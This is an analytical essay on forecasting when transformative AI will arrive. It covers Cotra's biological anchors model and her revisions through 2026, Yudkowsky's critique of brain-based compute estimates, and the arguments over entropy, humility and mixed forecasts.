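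- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, multiply to a factor of nearly ten. In the worked example for the medium horizon, this alone brings the crossing forward from 2044 to 2041.
- A result known as Chinchilla pushed the other way. Cotra had assumed that the number of training examples grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, and DeepMind's researchers found that it should grow in direct proportion, so a brain-sized network needs more data than she had thought.

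The Chinchilla result started an argument among Cotra's readers. One objected that developers could still use the old recipe, so the discovery of a better one could only bring TAI closer. That is right if the question is how much compute a given level of performance requires. But Cotra's model fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs, so the same discovery raises its estimate of the compute TAI requires. The objector replied that nobody should trust the brain comparison enough to let it outweigh the fact that developers had learned to train models with less compute.

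Other reasons came from outside the model. Its trends for chips, algorithms and budgets continue regardless of what AI systems can do along the way. Cotra now expected useful systems to attract more investment in research and to do some of that research themselves, speeding up progress before TAI arrived. AI had also advanced faster on several benchmarks than forecasters had predicted. The model provides no benchmark predictions to compare with these results, because it does not link brain-sized amounts of computation to particular skills. She compared the problem to asking how well mice could code if people had bred them for coding over millennia. She was unsure how much the benchmark results should change her forecast.

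She ranks the new definition first and the correction to chip prices, the most straightforward fix to an input, last. So the median moved from 2050 to 2040 more because she changed what would count as transformative than because she had better measurements of anything in the model. Because the new definition is easier to meet, comparing the two medians directly exaggerates how much her view of the pace of AI had changed.

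The new numbers look like judgments rather than the output of rerunning the model. Readers noticed that the chance of TAI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training could not keep growing so fast for decades, so the yearly chance should eventually fall. One reader agreed that growth would slow at some point, but said that only someone fairly sure of the timing should put the drop right at 2040. On reflection, Cotra was tempted to move the year by which she gives TAI a 10% chance from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

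She acknowledged social pressures on her forecast. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to revise too little. There was also pressure to shorten her timelines, because most of her friends had short ones, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short.

### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

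Cotra now works at METR and mostly forecasts narrower milestones than TAI. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that, by the end of the year, the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to AI that beats the world's leading expert in every field. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a February interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she expected AI to become better than the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s.

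Cotra's clearest recent statement of a median is about "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that, together with the factories, mines and robots they depend on, could keep growing in number if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, debate when this will happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, so by about 2036. Lee gives a median of 50 years and less than a 10% chance within 20. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone, and it is hard to see how AI could run an entire industrial base without being able to transform the economy. Her median for TAI, if she still holds one, should therefore be no later than the mid-2030s.

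That forecast does not come from the 2020 model. Cotra says her 50% rests on expecting companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, and on expecting large gains in general intelligence. She and Lee disagree about whether poor hardware or poor AI is holding humanoid robots back, how often the robots will break down, and whether AI can learn the unwritten knowledge of the people who run chip factories. Their dispute does not involve the amount of computation needed to train a brain-sized network.

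For software, she now uses measurements of existing systems. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, up from just under five hours. Within two months she thought this was much too low, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). In August, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of her other predictions and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She did not automatically raise her odds on the extreme outcomes to match, because she had chosen the milestones partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

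By November she sounded more alarmed. METR had found that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That is a simple extrapolation, not a median. She also called for far more and better evidence.

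Her recent work still uses one of the numbers that the biological anchors report used to estimate when TAI would arrive. To judge how well Claude had learned to play Pokémon, she compared the computation it used with that of a ten-year-old's brain, which she put at 10^15 FLOP per second, the same central estimate as in 2020. By that measure, Claude seemed to learn the game considerably more efficiently than the child.

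## Whether a comparison with biology can support a median

Cotra uses computation as a common measure for brains and machines, both in her 2020 model and when she compares Claude with a ten-year-old. Yudkowsky rejects using that measure to estimate when AGI will arrive.

### Three quantities and one graph

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Write C(t) for the computing power available in year t, K(t) for knowledge in that year, and H(K) for the hardware that someone with knowledge K would need. AGI becomes possible in the first year for which

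**C(t) ≥ H(K(t))**

Forecasters have good graphs of computing power over time (C), but nobody has a graph of knowledge (K), and almost nothing is known about how the hardware requirement depends on knowledge (H). Yudkowsky predicts that knowledge will grow, that the hardware requirement will therefore fall, and that available computing power will eventually meet it. But to name a year he would need all three functions, and a more precise graph of computing power would not supply the other two. He compares forecasters who refine such graphs to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

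Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum. Suppose the cleverest people have an IQ of 190. The danger begins in 15 years if the minimum is now 200, and in 90 years if it is 250. He thinks that averaging several rough estimates of the minimum would not help.

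Cotra's model is in a somewhat better position than this. Its crossing condition has the same form as Yudkowsky's, with the requirement R ÷ g(y) in place of H(K(t)). A forecaster needs only one graph, of the requirement in each year, rather than separate graphs of knowledge and of the hardware needed at each level of knowledge. Researchers can measure how fast the requirement falls for tasks that machines already perform, and hope that the requirement for TAI falls at a similar rate. But nobody has trained TAI, so they have to estimate the level of its requirement from biology. That level corresponds to today's minimum IQ in the joke.

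A rough calculation shows how much the median depends on the ceiling that biology supplies. Suppose a forecaster knows only that 10^23 FLOP was not enough with 2020 algorithms, and spreads the probability for R evenly over the orders of magnitude between there and some ceiling. If the ceiling is 10^41, Cotra's figure for evolution, the median requirement is 10^32 FLOP, which becomes affordable in about 2038 on the trends she uses for the medium horizon. With a ceiling of 10^50, the year is about 2059, and with no ceiling there is no median. Anyone who rejects the comparison with biology therefore needs to find a ceiling somewhere else or rely on intuition, as Yudkowsky does. He admits that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050, but he doesn't expect anyone's probabilities on this question to be very good.

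### The 20-watt test

Yudkowsky argues that if comparing a computer's use of resources with the brain's were a valid way to date AGI, it would work as well for energy as for computation. A human brain uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Because the comparison fails for energy, he rejects it for computation too.

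The natural reply is that brains and computers use energy very differently. Neurons burn fuel from food to pump ions across their membranes, while chips switch electric currents with transistors. Yudkowsky answers that they will also use computation very differently. The energy comparison only looks sillier because people know how both use energy, but not how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will. He sees no reason to expect two unknown quantities to be close together. In his words, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He adds that anyone who learned the details of both would see huge differences and give up the comparison, so a forecaster who can foresee that reaction should give it up now.

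This test works against the view that systems with the same abilities use similar amounts of every resource. Cotra needs only the narrower claim that computation is informative about ability, and the test refutes that claim only if computation is no more closely related to ability than energy is.

Computation is a better measure than energy in at least one respect, because the amount of arithmetic depends on the program rather than the hardware. If a company moves a trained network from old chips to new ones, its power use may fall tenfold, but the network still does the same arithmetic and gives the same answers. However, two programs can play chess equally well while doing very different amounts of arithmetic, so FLOP counts are not comparable across algorithms. An AGI will probably not run the brain's algorithm, so this advantage does not show that computation is good enough to support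 a median.

Karnofsky accepts the challenge and, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, says when a forecast based on watts would interest him. There would have to be a sensible measure of the power that goes into useful computation, and no better measure available. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power. It would also have to be reaching insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and starting to see and recognise speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks computation meets these conditions.

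Machines' steady improvement with more computation is well established, but putting brains on the same curve requires comparisons with animals, and those are loose. Cotra judged that AlphaStar, which plays a multiplayer online game and does about as much computation as a honeybee, was also about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at.

### What the brain can establish

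Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform any task as well as the brain does, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second.

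His main method is to count signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He expects the same range to cover learning, though he is less sure of that.

Carlsmith also uses the brain's 20-watt power consumption to put an upper limit on how much computation it could be doing. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Energy use is therefore some evidence of what a mind requires, but only because it limits computation from above.

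Carlsmith compares the exercise to planning a bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, though a better design might use far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to, but an engineer can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. This reasoning passes the 20-watt test because Carlsmith assumes only that a model which reproduces the signals between the brain's cells would have the brain's abilities, not that an AGI will use computation the way a brain does.

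He is estimating what it takes to run such a system, but somebody still has to create the software. Carlsmith offers a partial answer. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write, so a forecaster who estimates the computation and data needed for training has partly accounted for the missing knowledge. This is a good reply to the three-factor argument, because developers can make up for some of what they don't know by using more computation. In the extreme case, someone who knew nothing about strategy could play perfect Go by searching every possible game with an absurdly large computer.

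Alexander tests that reply with a parody. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and is about 350 kilometres across (Alexander allows him an error of one order of magnitude). The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years, so he concludes that they will be as big as the Moon, and able to travel through space, in 2052. When someone objects that size isn't what makes a spaceship, he replies that you could stand the ship on its end and climb it. The parody works because making a ship longer brings it no closer to being a rocket. Neural networks are different, since giving them more computation has repeatedly made them more capable. But the Victorian also takes his target size from an object that got into space by a completely different route, and that mistake is still a problem for Cotra.

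### The missing conversion factor

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why the biological figures couldn't be useful. If an unknown quantity depends on several others, learning more about any one of them ought to help. Nobody knows how efficient AI will be compared with the brain, but a forecaster can assign a probability distribution to that too.

Knowing how much computation the brain performs helps in estimating the training requirement for transformative AI, but perhaps not by much. We can write the requirement as R = B × E, where B is the brain's computation per second and E is a conversion factor that covers everything else, including how efficient AI is and how much training it needs. If, for example, B is uncertain by two orders of magnitude either way and E by six, and the errors are independent, their squares add, so R is uncertain by √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3 orders of magnitude.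 Measuring B perfectly would reduce that only to 6.

Even an exact value for B wouldn't tell a forecaster where to centre the distribution for E, and moving that centre by one order of magnitude moves the median of R by the same amount. A forecaster therefore needs evidence about E to use the brain as the middle of a forecast and not just as a limit.

The most direct evidence is Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, which Cotra used in setting her efficiency penalties. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the comparison makes the method feel less mystical, since nature usually wins by only a few orders of magnitude. But he also notes that the estimates span five orders of magnitude and change over time. Solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades ago and may be better than it a few decades from now. A ratio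 that changes this much as technology improves gives only a rough, temporary centre for a forecast.

People who study the brain's efficiency directly don't agree either. The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that if brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency, then economically competitive AGI has to resemble them, and will use computation and data "in predictable brain like ways". That would supply the connection Yudkowsky says is missing, but he believes brains are very far from those limits. Much of the essay's argument also concerns energy, and one commenter objected that a brain could be excellent at saving energy and still use many computations. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* expresses doubt that the brain gets dramatically more "thinking per FLOP" than GPT-3, and suggests it probably gets less. It also presents an imagined opponent, who thinks the fair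 comparison is with a network of the brain's size, which the brain would easily beat. So even people who accept FLOP as a way to compare minds disagree about whether the machine or the brain gets more from each one.

### Does compute drive progress?

The top-voted comment on Yudkowsky's essay came from Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute. Shulman defends focusing on computing power without relying on biology. He says AI progress has come from more compute, more human research and the passage of time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour on AI has grown by only a few. More compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments and because some methods only become attractive on large machines. Shulman argues that forecasters should model all the inputs but give "pride of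 place" to the one that has changed most.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, countered this argument by pointing out that the amount of research labour determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are. If the same hundred people work on a problem for thirty years, labour stays constant but knowledge keeps growing. Slow growth in labour therefore doesn't justify ignoring what the labour produces.

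Shulman agreed that when two trends rise together, the trends alone can't show which matters more, but he pointed to evidence that separates them. Researchers have run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. They have also looked at what happened when the supply of computation changed abruptly, as when graphics chips became available for general use. In his reading, hardware usually accounts for more of the improvement than software, especially if the software that hardware made possible is counted as part of hardware's contribution.

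Christiano had commissioned one of these experiments, on chess. It compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with the much newer Stockfish 8. With modern algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computation by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware matters more by this measure. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software matters far more, because the old algorithms basically can't reach that level with any amount of computation. Christiano concluded that the right measure depends on the question.

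For a forecaster of TAI, the question looks more like the one about 2015. TAI is well beyond what the algorithms of 2020 had achieved, and the chess result suggests that old algorithms can need only modestly more compute than new ones to perform at a level both can reach, but enormously more to perform just above it. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, similarly argued that hardware may be the better guide to progress in general, but software advances may still change the hardware that AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than chips improve.

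### What a FLOP of 2020 means

In the same comments, Mark Xu tried to explain why it makes sense to state requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms even if developers eventually use others. In his picture, each algorithm improves with more computation up to some range, beyond which returns fall steeply. New algorithms use each FLOP somewhat more efficiently, but mostly they extend that range. If researchers keep finding them soon after the computation becomes available, performance keeps rising with compute even though the algorithms change.

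On this view, a FLOP in some later year is worth N FLOP of 2020, and N rises along a fairly predictable curve.

Kosoy asked what the unit means if the algorithms of 2020 have already hit diminishing returns. Suppose f(C) is the performance of a 2020 algorithm with computation C, and F(C) is the performance of a later one. The exchange rate N is the number for which

**f(N × C) = F(C)**

If f levels off below F(C), no such number exists. Extra computation can't raise the old algorithm to the new one's performance, just as it couldn't raise Fritz to the chess level of 2015. A forecaster might instead extrapolate the smooth curve traced by successive algorithms, but Kosoy saw no obvious reason for that curve to stay smooth across very different methods. The extrapolation would also need a scale that covers both people and machines, something like a chess rating for real life. When another commenter,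 Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, Kosoy said the question was about the number's meaning rather than its size.

Cotra's definition of the 2020 requirement answers part of this. It involves a hypothetical team, about the size of the one behind the Go program AlphaGo, that starts a dedicated project in 2020, has two to five years, and can buy unlimited computation at 2020 prices. The requirement is the amount of computation the team would buy under the cheapest plan that succeeds. Cotra calls this definition convoluted but says it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought. The unit has a meaning even if more computation stops improving every existing algorithm, because the team has a few years to find a better one. If no plan would work with any amount of computation, the requirement is infinite, and Cotra's 10% for "none of these is enough"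 allows for something close to that.

The definition doesn't explain why the requirement should then fall at a steady rate. Nobody can observe the requirement either, because nobody will ever run the project. Xu conceded that the main problem is the starting distribution, which he wrote might be wrong in the same way that a forecast of TAI's needs in "1950-watt-equivalent" would be. His defence explains how to update a biological estimate as algorithms change, if somebody already has a good estimate.

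### Six years without a new paradigm

Yudkowsky expected new methods to upset the calculation. He mostly suspected that if developers simply made GPT-3 bigger, its improvement would soon level off. He also thought three decades was long enough for several big shifts in how researchers build AI. Karnofsky considered a shift quite possible but was less confident that one would come by 2040. Deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and the more frequent changes in earlier years may have reflected a lack of progress.

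Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 and saw no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. Most of the improvement since 2020 had come from larger data centres, and better methods had had the same effect as multiplying the available computation, which is how Cotra's model treats them. The main break in the trend came around 2024, when developers found that models did better if they used more computation while answering. Alexander considers that change too small to count as a new paradigm. AI has gone well past the level at which Yudkowsky thought it might stall, although developers have done more than enlarge GPT-3.

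This is good evidence for Shulman's and Xu's side, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may appear. He allowed that AGI might use familiar methods if it came soon. He also said that even a modest innovation within deep learning would ruin the calculation if it halved the compute needed much faster than every two years. Epoch estimates that better algorithms have been halving the compute needed about every eight months.

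None of this confirms the biological estimate of R. A forecaster who had picked a requirement of 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP at random could have used the same trends, and they would have held up just as well. Alexander thinks the anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but that is an impression. He also rules out Cotra's shortest horizon because AI can already do tasks that take people a few seconds, which confuses the time horizon METR measures with horizon length in training. He concludes that it is "still hard to tell" whether the anchors worked or Cotra was lucky.

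So far, the record can rule out only the lower estimates of how much compute TAI requires. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest training runs of mid-2026 were worth about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, assuming that Kosoy's worry about the unit can be set aside. That is well above the lifetime hypothesis's median of 10^28, yet no system has had the effects that define TAI. The short horizon's median of 10^31 is about twenty times the compute of those runs. At the same growth rate, developers will reach it around the end of 2027, or in about 2030 if better algorithms can contribute no more than the hundredfold gain that Cotra allowed.

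## Which way the estimate would err, and whether doubt should pull a forecaster towards it

Nobody yet knows how much computation TAI requires, but a critic may be able to show that a particular estimate is too high, which would be enough to disqualify it as a median. A median of 2050 means that TAI is equally likely to arrive before or after that year, so a forecaster with a good reason to think one is more likely should already have moved the date.

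Yudkowsky relies on this principle in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, both against the comparison with brains and against the date that Cotra derives from it.

The test needs care because the median of a sound forecast can still move predictably. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median is 28 years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 28 years away, so the median date has moved a year later, as the forecaster could have predicted it probably would. The probability of arrival by a fixed date, however, should not move predictably. A forecaster who says 50% by 2050, but expects next year's evidence to raise that to 60% on average, should say 60% now.

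### Knowledge only accumulates

Yudkowsky's main example is an estimate that somebody posted online in about 2006. The poster added up all the computation that animal brains had done before modern humans appeared, got roughly 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he thought the number ridiculously high at the time, although he had not foreseen that developers would train networks by gradient descent, the procedure of many small corrections behind today's systems. Re-running evolution appealed to people mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind. Since "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way", as he puts it, researchers were bound to learn something about how to design one sooner or later.

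He thinks the same is true of Cotra's estimate. Training a brain-sized network by gradient descent may be the cheapest method anyone can describe today, but researchers are always looking for something cheaper and quicker. He gave the example of "mixture of experts", which trains a large network as a set of smaller pieces. He expected some cheaper method to succeed, but not that one in particular.

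He also believes that AI could need far less computation than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second must take no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Brains compensate by running enormous numbers of neurons at once. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but sequential steps generally can't be divided among a thousand slow processors and done at the same time, so an engineer with fast chips has options that evolution never had. This is a good argument that designs needing less computation exist, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will find them.

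Cotra's model already includes a factor, g(y), by which better algorithms cut the compute requirement. Growing knowledge would therefore make her date too late only if the requirement fell faster or further than she assumed, or started lower. Yudkowsky replies that developers will take a different route rather than follow hers more efficiently. He may be right, but the model can still show how a saving of a given size from a different route would change the date. In the worked example for the medium horizon, a discovery that cut the requirement a thousandfold, on top of the progress Cotra assumed, would bring the crossing forward from 2044 to about 2036.

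An equally large error in the other direction would delay the crossing until around 2066, because by then only cheaper chips and economic growth would still be closing the gap. Even if the two errors are equally likely, they shift the crossing by very different numbers of years. This difference doesn't affect the median, which depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it.

### When new methods cost more

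Yudkowsky gives his imaginary opponents, who speak for Open Philanthropy, a good objection. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI in about 2010 because supercomputers would then match the brain's speed. If estimates based on biology are always too high, a critic at the time should have told Moravec to expect AGI even sooner, and the critic would have been wrong.

Alexander considers this a strong response. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that deep learning may be unable to produce AGI, in which case the world would have to wait decades or centuries for the right idea. Or the right method may need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning needs more than Moravec expected. Moravec did not allow for a long and expensive training phase, which was not how people built AI in 1988. Yudkowsky therefore predicts that Cotra will err in the opposite direction from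 Moravec, her best-known predecessor.

Yudkowsky answers that Moravec's figure was probably higher than an AGI strictly needs, and was also useless for predicting when one would arrive. He admits the objection has some force. As a teenager he wanted to beat Moravec's date, and owned a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005".

His answer makes sense if we separate the least computation that could ever produce AGI from the least that people in a given year would need, given what they know. Moravec may have overestimated the first and badly underestimated the second. The second can't rise over time, since nobody has to adopt a worse method, but we can't tell from this ratchet whether an estimate of today's amount is too high or too low. If a brain-sized network trained in Cotra's way would not become transformative, the true requirement in 2020 was higher than her estimate, and years of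 new knowledge might only bring it down to the figure she gave.

### The dilemma

The characters from Open Philanthropy then press the point. They ask Yudkowsky to choose between two positions:

- Cotra's method would probably work for about the computation she estimates. Her forecast is then a soft upper bound on the date, and cheaper methods will predictably beat it.
- Cotra's method would probably fail, or cost far more. Her forecast is then a poor upper bound, but there is also no reason to call it a predictable overestimate.

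Yudkowsky had rejected the upper bound because he doubted that Cotra's method would work, yet he also called her estimate predictably too high. When he writes out the objection to holding both views, he concedes that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now says that the biological estimate, on its own terms, reveals very little about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks Cotra's dates are too late based on his own model of AI.

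A little arithmetic shows why he had to separate the two claims. Let q be the probability that Cotra's route works and has produced AGI by 2050, and let r be the probability that some other method gets there by 2050 if hers doesn't. Then

**P(AGI by 2050) = q + (1 − q) × r**

If q is only 20% and r is 70%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 76%, so a median of 2050 is too late. If r is instead 30%, the chance is 44% and the same median is too early. A forecaster can therefore expect Cotra's method to fail and still consistently think her date is too late. But that forecaster is relying almost entirely on r, which has little to do with how much computation brains do.

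The revision leaves the direction-of-error test much weaker than it first appeared. Yudkowsky's argument gives readers a reason to distrust 2050, but it gives only those who share his model of AI a reason to prefer an earlier date, such as 2035, to a later one, such as 2070. His preference for earlier dates now looks better, since Astral Codex Ten no longer describes a date in the 2050s as plausible, but he now attributes that preference to his own model.

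### Between evolution and a single brain

Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should use two bad anchors rather than one. The upper anchor is the computation evolution used to produce brains, and the lower anchor is the computation of a single brain. He supposes that people in 1960 knew so little that, even with an unlimited computer, their quickest way to AGI would have been a giant evolutionary contest between programs, using about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent searches much more efficiently. He reckons that it has already cut the computation required by ten orders of magnitude, and he expects the requirement to keep falling towards the lower anchor.

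This picture is useful because it directs attention to what is changing. Yudkowsky supports it only half-heartedly, calling it a clever argument for people who will go on making mostly the same mistakes. His preferred reference point is an imagined textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He also warns against extrapolating the movement to get a date, partly because researchers may already know things that outsiders don't.

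His figure of ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020 implies a halving about every 1.8 years, only slightly faster than the two years Cotra assumed for her medium and long horizons. So he and Cotra are closer on the past pace of progress than the tone of the essay suggests.

Kokotajlo, in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, replied that Cotra's framework already does what Yudkowsky recommends. It puts nearly all the probability between the lifetime hypothesis at the low end and the evolution hypothesis at the high end, and has a setting that moves the probability downwards as algorithms improve. Kokotajlo agreed that the median was too late. He thought that ordinary progress might be slower than a halving every two and a half years, but that occasional breakthroughs made the overall rate faster. He therefore favoured changing the settings and keeping the framework.

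He is right about the structure, but the settings rule out most of the movement Yudkowsky has in mind. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement can fall by three orders of magnitude at most, whereas a halving every 1.8 years would lower it by five by 2050. Even the requirement under her evolution hypothesis can fall only from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP, which is still a trillion times the 10^24 FLOP a brain performs by age 32. The weights on the six hypotheses don't change over time either. A forecaster who expects AI research to move steadily from something like evolution to something like childhood would have to remove those limits.

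Kokotajlo goes further and discards the six hypotheses when he uses the model himself. He enters his own probabilities for each order of magnitude of computation, with biology as only one influence on them. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, objected that the main difficulty remains, because the forecaster still has to know how much computation AGI takes. Shimi added that anyone who really knew how to turn computation into AGI would be very close to building it. Kokotajlo's version at least makes it clear that the median comes from the forecaster's judgment, so readers can ask what that judgment is based on.

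### The argument from humility

Some people accept that the biological estimate is shaky but still think doubt should move a forecaster towards it. Humbali, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue who considers himself a defender of Open Philanthropy, holds this view. Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy did not argue this way, but he had recently met someone who seemed offended that he wasn't moving towards its timelines to the extent that he was unsure of his own.

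Humbali's argument depends on **entropy**, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If p_i is the probability of arrival in year i, the entropy is

**H = −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i**

Entropy is measured in bits, and spreading the same shape of curve over twice as many years adds one bit. A forecaster with an early median usually puts a lot of probability on a few years, so the entropy is low. Cotra's curve stretches over a century, so its entropy is higher. Humbali argues that being less confident means having higher entropy, so anyone who doubts an early forecast should move towards Cotra's.

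Yudkowsky responds with a much wider curve. Our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might put the median arrival another 50,000 years away. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, this curve has nearly 11 bits more entropy than one with a median 28 years away, so it is far humbler by Humbali's standard. Yet it gives AGI only about a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, and Humbali has to admit that announcing a 99% chance of no AGI in that time would sound wildly overconfident.

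A forecast can thus spread its probability over many years and still imply high confidence about whether AGI will come soon. Humbali retreats to claiming that a median about thirty years away, with the probability spread over the next century, is as uncertain as a person can realistically be. He says an earlier median would be overconfident that AGI is near, and a later one overconfident that it isn't. But this treats his own forecast as the definition of humility without giving a reason.

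More entropy can mean an earlier date. One reader pointed out that moving probability from the peak around 2050 to the years just ahead makes the curve both flatter and earlier. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within four decades, with probabilities of 10% for the 2020s, 20% for the 2030s, 40% for the 2040s and 30% for the 2050s. The entropy is 1.85 bits and the median is 2045. Giving each decade 25% raises the entropy to 2 bits, the maximum for four decades, and moves the median to 2040.

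David A. Dalrymple traces the confusion to a choice that the usual formula conceals. Entropy is only defined relative to a baseline, which says how much weight each outcome gets before anyone looks at the evidence. With m_i as the baseline weight of year i, the full formula is

**H = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i ÷ m_i)**

The ordinary version sets every baseline weight m_i to 1, which treats all years alike. That is reasonable for a shuffled pack of cards, where swapping two cards changes nothing, but years aren't interchangeable. The future also has no last year, so the probability can always be spread more thinly, and no curve has the most entropy. If the baseline is a proper probability distribution, the curve with the most entropy is the baseline. Maximum entropy is therefore a sensible standard of ignorance only to the extent that the baseline was a sensible forecast.

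The choice of baseline can change the median by decades. Suppose someone knows only that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away. If every year is equally likely, the median is about 50 years away. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that a wait of one to two years is as likely as one of 32 to 64, the median is 10 years away. Both distributions have maximum entropy relative to their own baselines, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. In Dalrymple's account, Humbali starts with a baseline that treats all years alike and, when that leads to absurd results, substitutes the forecast that he and his friends already hold.

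### What a mixture does to the median

There is a more careful way to turn doubt into numbers. A forecaster can give a weight w to the possibility that another forecast is the one to trust, and average the two curves year by year. Yudkowsky hasn't published a median, though Alexander mentions in Astral Codex Ten that he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not altogether seriously. For illustration, take a short forecast with a median of 2032 and a long one with a median of 2050, both made at the start of 2022. If each gives AGI a constant chance of arriving every year, the median of the mixture is t years away, where

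**(1 − w) × 2^(−t/10) + w × 2^(−t/28) = 1/2**

Each power of two is the probability, on that forecast, that AGI has still not arrived after t years.

| Weight on the 2050 forecast | Median of the mixture | Chance of AGI before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2032 | 71% |
| 10% | 2033 | 68% |
| 25% | 2034 | 62% |
| 50% | 2038 | 54% |
| 75% | 2043 | 45% |
| 100% | 2050 | 36% |

Anyone who gives the longer forecast some credence should move their median towards 2050, but only slightly if they give it a low weight. A forecaster who sees a one-in-ten chance that the biological estimate deserves trust should move the median by less than a year. Even with equal weights, the combined median is 2038, three years earlier than the midpoint of the two medians, because the shorter forecast contributes most of the probability in the early years.

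In each row below, the forecaster has 75% confidence in the 2032 forecast and gives the other 25% to an alternative, and only the alternative changes between rows.

| Alternative forecast | Median of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Median of 2027 | 2030 |
| Median of 2032, but more spread out | 2032 |
| Median of 2050 | 2034 |
| Median 50,000 years away | 2038 |

The same 25% doubt can move the median date earlier, later or not at all, depending on the alternative, which is all that differs between the rows. Doubt about the model is therefore a reason to move towards 2050 only if the forecaster also has a reason to expect a date near 2050 should the model be wrong. Very wide alternatives can also badly distort the median. If the forecaster gives half the weight to the 50,000-year curve, the median moves to nearly a century away.

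A couple of readers of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* objected that a forecaster's curve should already include the possibility of error, and if it does, mixing in more doubt counts the same doubt twice. Another suggested asking what kind of error is likely. Someone who has miscalculated should move back towards what they believed before the calculation. Someone who has overlooked the right explanation can still ask what the overlooked possibilities probably have in common. Yudkowsky could say that they share a method that needs less compute than Cotra's, and a sceptic could say that they share an obstacle nobody has thought of. Either would be a reason to move the estimate in a particular direction, which general humility doesn't provide.

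### When other people's forecasts should count

Another person's forecast is still evidence if that person knows something relevant or has a record of judging similar questions well, and if the forecaster hasn't already taken the same information into account. Its weight in the mixture should depend on those things, not on how wide the other person's curve is or how respectable that person looks.

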